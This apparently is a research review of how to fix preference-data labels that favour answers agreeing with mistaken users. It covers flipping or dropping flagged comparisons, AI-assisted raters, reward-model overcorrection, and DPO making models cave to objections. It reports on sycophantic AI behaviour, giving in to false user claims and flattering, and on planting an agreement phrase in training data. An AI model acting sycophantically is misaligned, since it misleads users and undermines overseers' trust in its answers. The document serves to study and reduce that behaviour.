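On HH-RLHF, flipping worked almost as well as removal, but on PKU-SafeRLHF it did very badly. To find out why flipping so often failed, Yeh and Li read 50 comparisons the vote had flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to write product descriptions without any product data, and both answers were generic or made up. Flipping the label in these cases still left a bad answer as the preferred one. Some of the other flagged labels had been correct, so flipping made them wrong.

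The problem of two bad answers should matter less for faulty comparisons, because when one answer accepts a false claim and the other corrects it, one of them has the fact right. The problem of wrongly flagged labels is just as serious here. Yeh and Li could not say how common such labels were, since no dataset records which labels are truly wrong, so their benchmark cannot show whether flipping would have worked best with a more precise detector. They also measured success by general quality as judged by a reward model, which may itself favor answers that agree with the user.

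Voting by reward models would be a risky way to find this kind of faulty comparison. If raters chose the agreeing answer in 60 of 100 mixed pairs on false claims, ten reward models trained on those labels may all learn to prefer agreement and would then mark the 40 sound labels as faulty. Flipping 20 of those would raise the score gap in favor of agreement from 0.41 to 1.39. Public reward models trained on other data are not a safe substitute, because the five that Fein and colleagues tested sided with wrong suggestions on 24% to 63% of questions. Both approaches are good at finding labels that depart from the general pattern in the data, but a bias that many raters share is part of that pattern.

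### What dropping costs

Dropping a faulty comparison also discards anything else a model could have learned from it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for a different fault, the tendency of raters and reward models to favour bold text, lists and other formatting. They conclude that filtering alone is inadequate because it removes a substantial part of the training data and leaves a weaker model. The loss is large because lists are so common, appearing in about 35% of preferred answers and 28% of the others in UltraFeedback.

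Faulty comparisons are much rarer, so this objection is a weaker argument against dropping them. It would apply to a developer who dropped every comparison in which the preferred answer agrees with the user, or who used a detector with many false alarms. At 19% precision, dropping the flagged comparisons loses more than four sound ones for each faulty one. Even that loss may be tolerable, since Yeh and Li varied the share of data that two of their methods removed and got the best results by removing roughly 20% to 30%, although the pattern differed between datasets.

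Another result from Zhang and colleagues is more worrying for any kind of relabeling. They removed every comparison containing bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. Shown pairs of answers identical except for bold text, it still preferred the bold one 57.5% of the time. They then added comparisons in which only the preferred answer had a list. With these making up just 0.14% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 71.5%.

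That share is close to the estimated 0.15% of faulty comparisons in OLMo 3's dataset, which suggests that the faults a detector misses could still matter. The parallel is loose, however, because a reward model can recognise a list much more easily than a false claim. The rest of Zhang and colleagues' data also contained no examples in which the answer with a list was rejected, whereas in OLMo 3's dataset, the correcting answer is preferred in about nine mixed pairs on false stances for each one in which it is rejected.

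### No direct test yet

A limited search found no study that relabels only these faulty comparisons and then retrains a model. Blank and colleagues reversed every label in OLMo 3's preference data, including the sound ones. The closest experiments therefore concern harmful compliance, votes against refusals, formatting and general noise. Flipping did badly when detectors flagged many kinds of problem at once. It did well against the two safety faults, where most of the affected comparisons had the same problem and the rejected answer was an acceptable refusal. Comparisons that favor agreeing with a mistaken user resemble the safety faults in both respects, provided that someone has checked the user's claim and the correcting answer is a good one.

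To test this directly, researchers could confirm a set of faulty comparisons by hand, then train otherwise identical reward models with those labels kept, dropped, flipped or softened. Xiao and Aranguri's results show that the test would also need a control in which the same number of random labels are dropped or flipped. Researchers would then test the models on new prompts from users who are right and users who are wrong, using answers whose correctness is known. Held-out labels from the original raters would give a misleading result. Wang and colleagues found that their unrepaired reward models scored better than the repaired ones on the original validation labels because the unrepaired models had learned to reproduce the raters' errors.

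## Can AI assistance help human raters choose the correcting answer?

AI assistance can help raters who don't know whether the user is right, and the safest kind tested so far shows them evidence without a conclusion. Adding a verdict makes raters more accurate when the verdict is right but less accurate when it is wrong. Most of the experiments had people check facts or review code, so they are only indirect evidence of how well raters would choose between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them.

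### Why raters pick the agreeing answer

Raters may pick the itinerary that treats Sydney as the capital because they don't know the capital, because they share the user's mistake, or because they prefer the kinder reply. A fact check could help in the first two cases, although a rater who is sure the capital is Sydney may distrust it. Raters who know the capital but prefer the kinder reply need a reason to put accuracy above kindness.

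Sharma and colleagues studied the first problem in 2023 by giving raters persuasive falsehoods and no means of checking them. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from a podcast on diet myths and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false answers. GPT-4 generated the rest, which one of the researchers checked. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability that Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, assigned to each being true. The easiest level includes the claim that 5G caused the coronavirus, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun is yellow when viewed from space.

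In each prompt, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. Sharma and colleagues prepared three kinds of answer:

- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right"
- an explained correction, in which a model refutes the claim in a paragraph
- an agreeing answer, for which they told the same model to deceive the reader subtly, generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

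Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. An explained correction is therefore much more likely to be preferred, which is another reason to add an explanation to a curt "No, it's Canberra" before asking anyone to compare it with a full itinerary.

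Five crowdworkers then compared the agreeing answer with the explained correction for each misconception, making 1,330 judgements. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Sharma and colleagues gave them minimal instructions, showing them the prompt and the two answers, asking which was better and telling them not to look anything up.

The agreeing answers were probably more persuasive than most in a real dataset, since each was the best of 4,096 attempts at deception. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. Still, the experiment shows why collecting more votes from unaided raters may not be enough. If each of five raters independently picks the correction 60% of the time, a majority vote picks it 68% of the time. On a hard claim where each rater picks it only 40% of the time, the majority vote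 picks it 32%.

Better judgement would have led to far fewer agreeing answers. In a related test, Sharma and colleagues had a model write 4,096 deceptive answers to each misconception and let different judges choose among them. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model chose an agreeing answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge, which always chose a truthful answer if there was one, chose an agreeing answer only about 25% of the time.

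### Choosing who reviews the labels

The second problem, that a rater may share the user's mistake, depends partly on who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues call this self-agreement, and on that basis they conjecture that labels are more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Someone who has just told an assistant that Sydney is the capital almost certainly believes it, while an independent rater may not.

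Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters who share a misconception pick the agreeing answer 90% of the time and other raters pick it 30% of the time. If the mistaken users label the answers themselves, the agreeing answer wins 90% of the comparisons. If independent raters label them and 20% of those raters share the misconception, it wins 42%, so the correcting answer wins more often. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. Chatbot Arena, where voters write their own prompts, doesn't show a higher rate of faulty preferences than HH-RLHF, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

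Independent raters can also make the same mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who work under the same stressful conditions may come to prefer the same kind of comforting answer. Developers often check label quality by measuring how often raters agree, but a team whose members all prefer comforting answers will pass that check.

Their arithmetic shows how much a second opinion from the same team might be worth. If n raters share working conditions and their judgements have a correlation of ρ, the number of effectively independent raters falls by a factor of

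1 + (n − 1) × ρ

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much independent information as 48. The correlation is an assumption because nobody has measured it directly among preference raters. Most of the public evidence about stress in this kind of work comes from content moderation. The hypothesis also concerns all comforting answers, whether or not the user is mistaken. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for signs of the hypothesized effect in existing data, such as preferences that drift during a long session or after many distressing prompts.

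A developer can easily act on both ideas by sending a flagged comparison to someone who did not write the prompt and works on a different team from the original rater.

### Putting accuracy before tone

Written instructions are the most direct way to correct a rater who knows the fact but prefers the kinder answer. They could say that when one answer accepts a user's false statement and the other corrects it, raters should choose the correction even if it is less friendly. They should also say that answers should agree with a user who is right. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's contractors the opposite priority when they labelled training data, telling them to put helpfulness first.

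Sharma and colleagues tried something similar on a reward model. Before it scored the answers, they inserted a message in which the user asks for a purely factual assessment and a polite correction of any mistake. The reward model then chose agreeing answers less often, though still far more often than the ideal judge. This suggests that it could detect that some corrections were more accurate but normally gave accuracy too little weight. People may respond differently to such an instruction, and it can't give raters facts they don't know.

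### Critiques of the answers

A critique can give the rater the missing fact. For the Canberra comparison, a critic might note beside the first answer that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra, and note beside the second that the answer ignores the request for an itinerary. The rater would then see each answer's main fault.

Early experiments found that critiques make people notice more faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), raters working alone found something to criticise in 54% of a model's answers. With model-written critiques, they found something in 78%, and their average rating of the answers fell from 5.6 to 4.9. The critiques barely changed how long they took. However, minor criticisms increased the most, and finding more faults doesn't show that the raters judged the answers more accurately.

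McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then compared how many of these bugs people and models found. The contractors who reviewed the code had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, yet OpenAI's critic, CriticGPT, caught substantially more of the bugs. It also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments when they considered them wrong.

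In another result, closer to relabeling, CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked flawless, mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. A critic can therefore draw a rater's attention to mistakes that earlier raters missed. But the contractors' task was to write reviews, so the experiment doesn't show how often a critique would change a rater's choice between two answers.

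### Fact checks with and without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared nine forms of help on the same task. Raters recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. One group of raters saw none of this output, and each of the others saw a different part.

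The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. Its verdict was right for only 60.5% of them. Raters without help were right for 69.3%, and those who saw the search results and selected quotations were right for 73.3%. Showing raters this evidence was the only form of help that clearly improved overall accuracy. The next table shows why by giving each group's accuracy separately for sentences where the fact-checker's verdict was right and where it was wrong, including for groups that never saw the verdict.

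| What raters saw | Accuracy when the verdict was right | Accuracy when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Higher | Lower |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower |
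| All of these and the confidence score | 84% | Lower |

Raters who saw the reasoning and the verdict did best when the fact-checker was right, but they also tended to repeat its errors. Jain and colleagues had warned them in several places that the information could be misleading. The warnings did not prevent over-reliance, and the experiment couldn't measure their effect because every group with help got such warnings.

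The opposing arguments resemble a critique of each answer in a pair. They didn't mislead raters, but they didn't help either, perhaps because raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest version. Jain and colleagues also note that they had not trained the model to argue both sides.

Whether a verdict helps on balance depends on how often it is right. Let q be the share of cases in which it is right, G the gain in raters' accuracy in those cases and L the loss in the others. The verdict raises overall accuracy if

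q × G > (1 − q) × L

For the version with reasoning and a verdict, G was about 15 percentage points. With q at 60.5%, a loss of about 23 points in the other cases would cancel the gain. If q were 90% and G stayed the same, no loss could be large enough to cancel it. Showing the verdict may therefore be sensible when the critic is reliable, but it is riskier on doubtful cases, which developers are most likely to send to human raters.

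Jain and colleagues note a similar earlier result from Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), who found that retrieved passages did not cause over-reliance in a general fact-checking task. The title of that paper, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, sums up the danger of explanations, which is that wrong ones can be convincing.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in an experiment with 162 people. The participants read answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, and decided whether each was correct. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw a model's explanation.

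| Help | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column contains estimates calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates. The small differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people who read explanations missed far more of the errors. They were just as confident as the others, so asking raters how sure they were would not have revealed the problem.

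This was a hard test of explanations, because Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes objected anyway. The harm came mainly from answers that were lists or summaries. For short facts, such as where a study took place, the kind of help made no clear difference to accuracy. Explanations may therefore be less likely to mislead raters checking the capital of Australia than raters checking a complicated medical claim.

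### What over-reliance would do to a set of flags

The narrowed search in the earlier illustration flagged 2,038 comparisons, of which 1,710 were faulty and 328 were sound. Suppose a developer sends them all to raters and flips only the labels that the raters agree are faulty. If raters accept correct and incorrect flags at the rates implied by Irons and colleagues' results, the outcomes would be as follows.

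| Review | Correct flips | Wrong flips | Share of flips that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 1,710 | 328 | 84% |
| With the full source | 1,554 | 86 | 95% |
| With three paragraphs | 1,439 | 63 | 96% |
| With the model's explanation | 1,677 | 195 | 90% |

Raters who read explanations would approve more correct flips than raters who read paragraphs, but also about three times as many wrong ones. If a wrong flip does as much harm as a correct flip does good, explanations are slightly better than the full source. If it does three times as much harm, the full source is best, paragraphs are second, and explanations are well behind, but any form of review is better than none.

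The extra time is modest. At the speeds in the experiment, reviewing all 2,038 flags would take about 26 hours with full sources, 19 with paragraphs and 14 with explanations. Real comparisons would take longer because each contains two whole answers, but a developer with a few thousand flags could probably still use the slower method.

The order in which raters see the sources and the critic's verdict may matter too. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on AI advice if they must decide before seeing it. A rater could first read the sources and say whether Sydney is the capital, then see the critic's verdict, and then choose an answer.

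### Passing on the difficult cases

People don't have to review every flag. In another part of their study, Jain and colleagues had people decide only the cases in which the fact-checker wasn't confident. They ran it up to 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. When that share was 62% or less, as it was for 280 of the 1,918 sentences, they replaced the verdict with the raters' majority vote.

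| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Raters' majority vote | 80.6% |
| Fact-checker | 87.7% |
| Fact-checker, with unaided raters on low-confidence cases | 89.3% |
| Fact-checker, with raters who see evidence on low-confidence cases | 91.3% |

The combination works because raters did better than the fact-checker on the cases that were difficult for it, even though they did worse overall. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new data.

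These raters were not specialists, so a developer could send the remaining doubtful cases to an expert, such as a pharmacist for a claim about drug doses. If experts judged 95% of the 280 sentences correctly, overall accuracy would rise to about 92.7%. That would be only slightly better than raters with evidence, but it might justify the cost where a wrong label could teach a model to endorse something dangerous.

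The best form of help can also change as raters gain experience. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer made a clear difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output with the verdict and confidence score made raters less accurate than having no help. A developer running a long labelling project would need to keep checking whether the help still works, for instance by mixing in comparisons with known answers, some where the critic is right and some where it is wrong.

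## Does the reward model become neutral, or does it learn to reward disagreement?

The reward model can do either. A neutral one scores an answer by whether it is true, whatever the user believes. But if agreeing answers lose nearly every comparison in the training data, the model may instead learn to penalise agreement itself. When researchers planted a stock phrase of agreement in preference data, reward models seemed to reward or penalise it depending on whether it appeared mostly in chosen or rejected answers. That experiment used a phrase rather than false claims, so applying its result to relabeling is an inference.

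### Testing with users who are right

A fair test uses the same question with a user who is wrong and a user who is right. Suppose one user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, another says that Canberra is, and a third makes no claim. The reward model scores "The capital is Sydney" and "The capital is Canberra" for each user. Each answer agrees with one user and contradicts another, so differences in length and tone cancel out.

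As a simplification, suppose an answer gains t points for being true and a points for agreeing with the user. The agreeing answer's lead over the correcting one is then

- a − t when the user is wrong
- a + t when the user is right

The effect of agreement, a, is half the sum of the two leads, and the effect of truth, t, is half their difference. In a neutral reward model, a is zero and t is large. The invented scores below show how relabeling could succeed or go too far.

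| Reward model | Agreeing answer's lead, user wrong | Agreeing answer's lead, user right | a | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before relabeling | +0.4 | +1.6 | +1.0 | 0.6 |
| After, neutral | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| After, overcorrected | −1.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 |

A developer who tested only mistaken users would choose the overcorrected model, since it penalises agreement with those users most. But when a user correctly says that Australia's capital is Canberra, that model scores the Sydney answer slightly higher than the Canberra answer.

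The user who claims nothing shows whether the reward model knows the fact, which separates deference from ignorance.

Measuring only agreement with mistaken users has the same weakness when testing an assistant. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used DPO to train two assistants against sycophancy, which fell by 93% in one and 46% in the other. Reductions like these could come from better use of facts or from a general habit of objecting, and the only way to tell which is to test how the assistants respond to correct users.

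The reward models from before and after relabeling should be trained identically except for the relabeled comparisons, and the test questions should not appear in the training data. The test also has to be large, because correcting a few hundred labels may have a small effect. With 1,000 questions, a measured rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

### Planting a phrase in HelpSteer3

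In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) made nine versions of the preference dataset HelpSteer3. They added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to the start of one answer in 20%, 40% or 80% of the comparisons. They added it to the chosen answer in 30%, 50% or 70% of those comparisons and to the rejected answer in the rest.

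On each version they trained a standard reward model and a debiased one, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The debiased model has a small extra network that tries to work out which of the two answers contains the phrase, using the difference between the reward model's internal activations on them. Training penalises the reward model for carrying that information:

total loss = preference loss + λ × debiasing loss

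where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Li and colleagues then measured how often each model picked the better answer, first on clean comparisons and then with the phrase added to the worse answer.

| Phrase in chosen answer | Comparisons with phrase | Standard, clean | Standard, phrase added | Debiased, clean | Debiased, phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 85.5% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 93.6% |
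| 30% | 40% | 86.0% | 88.9% | 87.4% | 93.9% |
| 30% | 80% | 82.3% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 20% | 85.7% | 84.9% | 88.2% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 40% | 87.0% | 84.8% | 89.8% | 89.1% |
| 50% | 80% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 90.3% |
| 70% | 20% | 85.2% | 83.1% | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| 70% | 40% | 84.4% | 82.6% | 87.4% | 88.6% |
| 70% | 80% | 86.4% | 79.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

When the phrase had appeared mostly in chosen answers, adding it to the worse answer made the standard model less accurate. The largest drop, 6.7 points, came when 80% of the training comparisons contained the phrase. One would expect this if the model had learned to reward the phrase.

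When the phrase had appeared mostly in rejected answers, adding it to the worse answer made the standard model more accurate, by 2.9 to 8.4 points. Most likely, the model had learned to penalise the phrase, which made the worse answer easier to spot. An even split had the smallest effect on average, lowering accuracy by 0.8 to 2.2 points. Li and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so differences of a point or two could be chance, but the direction is the same at all three levels of contamination.

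The debiased model was 1.5 to 6.5 points more accurate than the standard one on all nine tests with the phrase added, but that doesn't make it neutral. Where the phrase had appeared mostly in rejected answers, adding it still raised the debiased model's accuracy by 3.8 to 6.5 points, so the debiased model probably penalised the phrase too. The test counts such a penalty as robustness because it never adds the phrase to the better answer, where the penalty would cause mistakes.

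Li and colleagues added a fixed phrase mostly to rejected answers, whether or not the user had claimed anything. Flipping faulty comparisons could have a similar effect, since it makes agreeing answers lose more often. The effect on real claims may be weaker or less regular, because a reward model can detect a fixed phrase without any factual knowledge and the phrase did not depend on the user making a claim.

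### Other experiments that changed the data

*From Constitutions to Control* tested whether more biased labels produce a more biased assistant, using gender stereotypes in job recommendations. The researchers took labels that went against a stereotype and flipped them with increasing probability. They trained ordinary reward models on the results, then fine-tuned assistants on the answers these models scored highest. As the probability of flipping rose, the assistants' recommendations matched the stereotypes substantially more often. The effect carried over to film recommendations, which the flipped labels didn't cover. This is direct evidence that changing labels can change later behaviour, though here the flips added bias rather than removing it.

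Li and colleagues also measured the effect of dropping biased comparisons. They added false preferences for bold text to 0.7% of a training set and false preferences for lists to 1.4%. The standard reward model then preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. Training without the biased examples brought these figures to 49.0% and 52.5%, close to the neutral 50%. However, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points on each of the four parts of RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Neutrality is also easier to define for formatting than for agreement, because bold text shouldn't affect the score at all, but a reward model should favor agreeing with the user when the user is right.

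In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between existing labels and the models trained on them by examining 2,500 comparisons from an earlier Skywork dataset. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

They then tested reward models trained on that dataset with pairs of answers rewritten to differ mainly in one feature. Across five features (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people judging the same pairs. Small imbalances in the labels may therefore grow into stronger preferences in the reward model. This part of the study didn't change any labels, so the cause could lie elsewhere in training.

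The sycophancy test used 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Here, the reward models preferred the sycophantic answers, which flattered the user, slightly less often than people did. Commercial language models acting as judges preferred them about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for people. This is another reason to ask a critic about the user's claim instead of asking which answer is better.

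Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases by adding new training comparisons. They took pairs in which neither answer was sycophantic, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to flatter the user, and kept the original chosen answer as the winner, so the flattering answer lost in every new comparison of this kind.

After this training, the reward models disagreed with the human majority about sycophancy in 44.4% of cases, up from 40.6%. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, since the models had already preferred flattery less than people did. The problem wasn't visible in the average over all five features, where disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench barely changed.

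The rise is evidence that one-sided examples can push a reward model too far, but it is small, at about four of the 100 test pairs for each reward model. Only three people judged each pair. The test also measured the reward models against human preferences rather than truth, and people may themselves like flattery too much. It did not cover whether the reward models had begun to penalise agreement with correct statements of fact, which would be more worrying.

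Efforts to remove a preference for length may have gone too far in a similar way. Fein and colleagues paired wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with correct ones, then had a language model expand the correct ones from an average of 171 words to 477. The Allen Institute for AI's reward model, whose developers had curated its training data to avoid a preference for length, picked the correct solution over the wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct one was short, but only 56.2% of the time when it was long. The three Skywork models also did worse with the long version, by 7.5 to 13.9 percentage points. The older DeBERTa model showed the opposite bias, picking the correct solution far more often when it was long. Fein and colleagues did not test the same model before and after curation, so the claim that curation caused the reversal is an inference.

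### Removing agreement from a finished reward model

To find the direction associated with agreement, Fein and colleagues gave each reward model prompts in which a user suggests an answer. They averaged its final-layer activations on replies that repeat the suggestion and subtracted the average on replies that give a different answer. Scaled to a length of 1, the result is a direction p that stands for agreement. For a new answer with activations h, they removed the part that lies along p,

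h′ = h − (p · h)p

and computed the score from h′.

Two rates measure the effect of a user's suggestion in both directions. The rate of caving is how often a reward model switches to a user's wrong suggestion on a question it would otherwise get right. The rate of help is how often a correct suggestion leads it to the right answer on a question it would otherwise get wrong. The figures below are averages over four equally weighted sets of questions.

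| Reward model | Caving, before | Caving, after | Help, before | Help, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Allen Institute for AI | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |

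On average, every model lost more help than it gained in resistance to wrong suggestions. The Allen Institute's model did worst, caving almost as often as before and keeping about a third of the help. On mathematics questions, its caving rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. Caving fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and help fell in 18.

A developer who measured only caving would have seen a modest success. Fein and colleagues conclude that user agreement overlaps with useful signals in the models' activations, so subtracting a single direction removes some of both. Relabeling may have an advantage because the training data can include cases where agreement is right and cases where it is wrong. These results don't show whether a reward model would learn the difference.

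### AI labels made under a rule against sycophancy

In *From Constitutions to Control*, three judges ranked answers under the same Anthropic principles but treated sycophancy differently. The reward model fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy, the one fitted to Qwen's gave it a weight close to zero, and the one fitted to the rankings of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, penalised it.

Here, sycophancy meant changing an assessment to suit the user. A grader compared each answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. To test the trained assistants, the researchers asked them to rate the same text out of five, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The average rating in the first case minus the average in the second is zero for a neutral assistant, positive for a sycophantic one and negative for one that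 tends to contradict the user.

Increasing the penalty on sycophancy brought this difference much closer to zero for all three models. This held for poems and mathematical solutions, which were in the training data, and for written arguments, which were not. Even strong penalties left some sensitivity to the user's opinion. The penalty changed the reward model's weights but not the labels, so this result is about correcting scores rather than relabeling. The test would also suit relabeled models because it can detect overcorrection.

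### Why comparisons with correct users have to stay

If a reward model is trained only on examples with mistaken users, and every label favours the correction, the data can't determine whether it learns to reward truth or disagreement. In the simple scoring model, the correcting answer leads by t − a, where t is the reward for truth and a is the reward for agreement. The correction has an 88% chance of winning both when t = 2 and a = 0 (only truth is rewarded) and when t = 0 and a = −2 (only agreement is penalised), so the two fit the labels equally well.

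When the user is right, the first reward model gives the agreeing answer an 88% chance of winning, while the second, which rewards disagreement, gives it 12%. The second may also be easier to learn, because a model can often recognise disagreement from the conversation alone but needs to know the relevant fact, such as the capital of Australia, to recognise the truth. Comparisons in which the user is right and the agreeing answer wins rule out the second model, because they depend on t + a.

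Their number matters most for facts on which the reward model cannot distinguish true answers from false ones. For those facts, t is zero, and a moves toward the log of the ratio of agreement's wins to disagreement's wins. The next table applies this to the counts of mixed pairs that Blank and colleagues published for OLMo 3, including those on unverifiable stances.

| Treatment | Wins for agreement | Wins for disagreement | a |
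|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2,100 | 3,960 | −0.63 |
| Drop the faulty comparisons | 1,700 | 3,960 | −0.85 |
| Flip the faulty comparisons | 1,700 | 4,360 | −0.94 |
| Flip them and discard every pair on a true stance | 410 | 4,180 | −2.32 |

These pairs already favour disagreement. Relabeling makes the imbalance somewhat worse, and discarding the pairs on true stances makes it much worse. To bring *a* back to zero after flipping, the developer would need about 2,700 more comparisons in which the winning answer agrees with a correct user. This calculation assumes a reward model with no information about the facts, and is not a forecast for OLMo 3. The assistant trained on this dataset became more likely to give in under pressure, so these pairs are not the only influence on its behaviour.

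Zero preference for agreement is a reasonable target but not always the best one. If users are right about 80% of the time on questions the reward model can't answer, a small preference for agreeing with them would be useful. How often this preference helps measures what a developer would lose by removing it.

Having equal numbers of corrected comparisons and comparisons with correct users won't be enough if the two groups differ in other ways. If all the corrected comparisons come from long chats and all those with correct users come from short exam questions, the reward model could learn to favour disagreement in chats and agreement in exams. If every winning correction begins with "Actually", the reward model may also learn to reward that word. Some comparisons should therefore have a correct user and a losing answer that begins with "Actually" and politely objects.

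The closest match for each corrected comparison is a copy that changes only what the user says. In the original, the user says Sydney, and the answer that names Canberra wins. In the copy, the user says Canberra, and the same answer wins. Because both comparisons contain the same two answers, length and tone can't reveal which one agrees with the user. The winning answer disagrees with the user in the original and agrees in the copy, so the reward model can predict both labels from which answer is true, but not from which one agrees with the user.

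This works only if the answers make sense for both users. "Actually, it's Canberra" is an odd reply to someone who has just said Canberra, so the developer may need to reword it as "The capital is Canberra, where parliament sits" in both comparisons. The even split in Li and colleagues' experiment supports this kind of balancing for a fixed phrase, but it is still an inference that it works for false claims. A developer could check by training one reward model with the twins and one without, then testing both on twins kept out of training.

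## Why can a model still give in to mistaken users after its preference data is cleaned?

Faulty labels are only one possible source of sycophancy. A model can also become sycophantic by learning from differences between the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers, even if no single comparison shows a model giving in to a user. It may also have been sycophantic before preference training. And a filter that removes open agreement with mistaken users can miss subtler forms. Experiments support each possibility, but none of those experiments involved correcting faulty comparisons in human-labelled data.

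### A habit that no single comparison shows

Blank and colleagues tested models in short conversations where the model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, the user objects, and the model answers again. The user might ask whether the model is sure or claim that an expert disagrees, but doesn't suggest another answer. All 49 model versions in the study could answer the 1,000 questions correctly at first, so any changed answer is wrong. Only 7.3% of MMLU's questions met this condition, so the questions tested are easy. The rate of giving in is the share of answers that change, averaged over 11 wordings of the objection.

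OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model gave in to mistaken users 12.5% of the time after fine-tuning on example answers, 31.6% after DPO, and 33.0% after the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Yet the DPO data contained no overt examples of giving in, and when the user was wrong, the preferred answer was usually the one that corrected them.

To find the source, Blank and colleagues trained separate models on the two main parts of the data. One was trained on answers from 23 models, judged by GPT-4.1, and gave in to mistaken users 21.1% of the time. The other was trained on pairs in which Qwen3-32B's answer was always preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's, and gave in 38.1% of the time (35% in the paper's main text). On the same test, Qwen3-32B gives in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%.

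They then reversed every label in the Qwen part, so that training favoured the small model's answers. The rate fell to 0.6%, well below its level before DPO. This is strong evidence that the comparisons caused the rise, but reversing them is not a solution. The resulting model scored 39.3% on MMLU, compared with 57.7% for the model trained on the original labels, partly because its wordier answers ran past the length limit. It still gave in 81.7% of the time when the user named a particular wrong option.

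### How the writers' habits reach the model

Because the labels in the Qwen part show only which model wrote an answer, training can reduce the loss by learning to tell the two writers apart. Let p_C(y) be the probability that the writer of the chosen answers would produce answer y, and p_R(y) the same for the writer of the rejected ones. The scores that best fit the labels are

s(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

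An answer scores 2.3 if the large model is ten times as likely as the small one to write it, whether or not the answer is true.

This formula gives a score of ln(13.6/0.6), or about 3.1, to a reply that gives in to an objection, and ln(86.4/99.4), or about −0.1, to one that stands firm. At an optimization strength of 1, this difference would raise the rate of giving in from 12.5% to 79%, and reversed labels would lower it to 0.5%. Both predicted changes are in the right direction, but the predicted rise is far too large.

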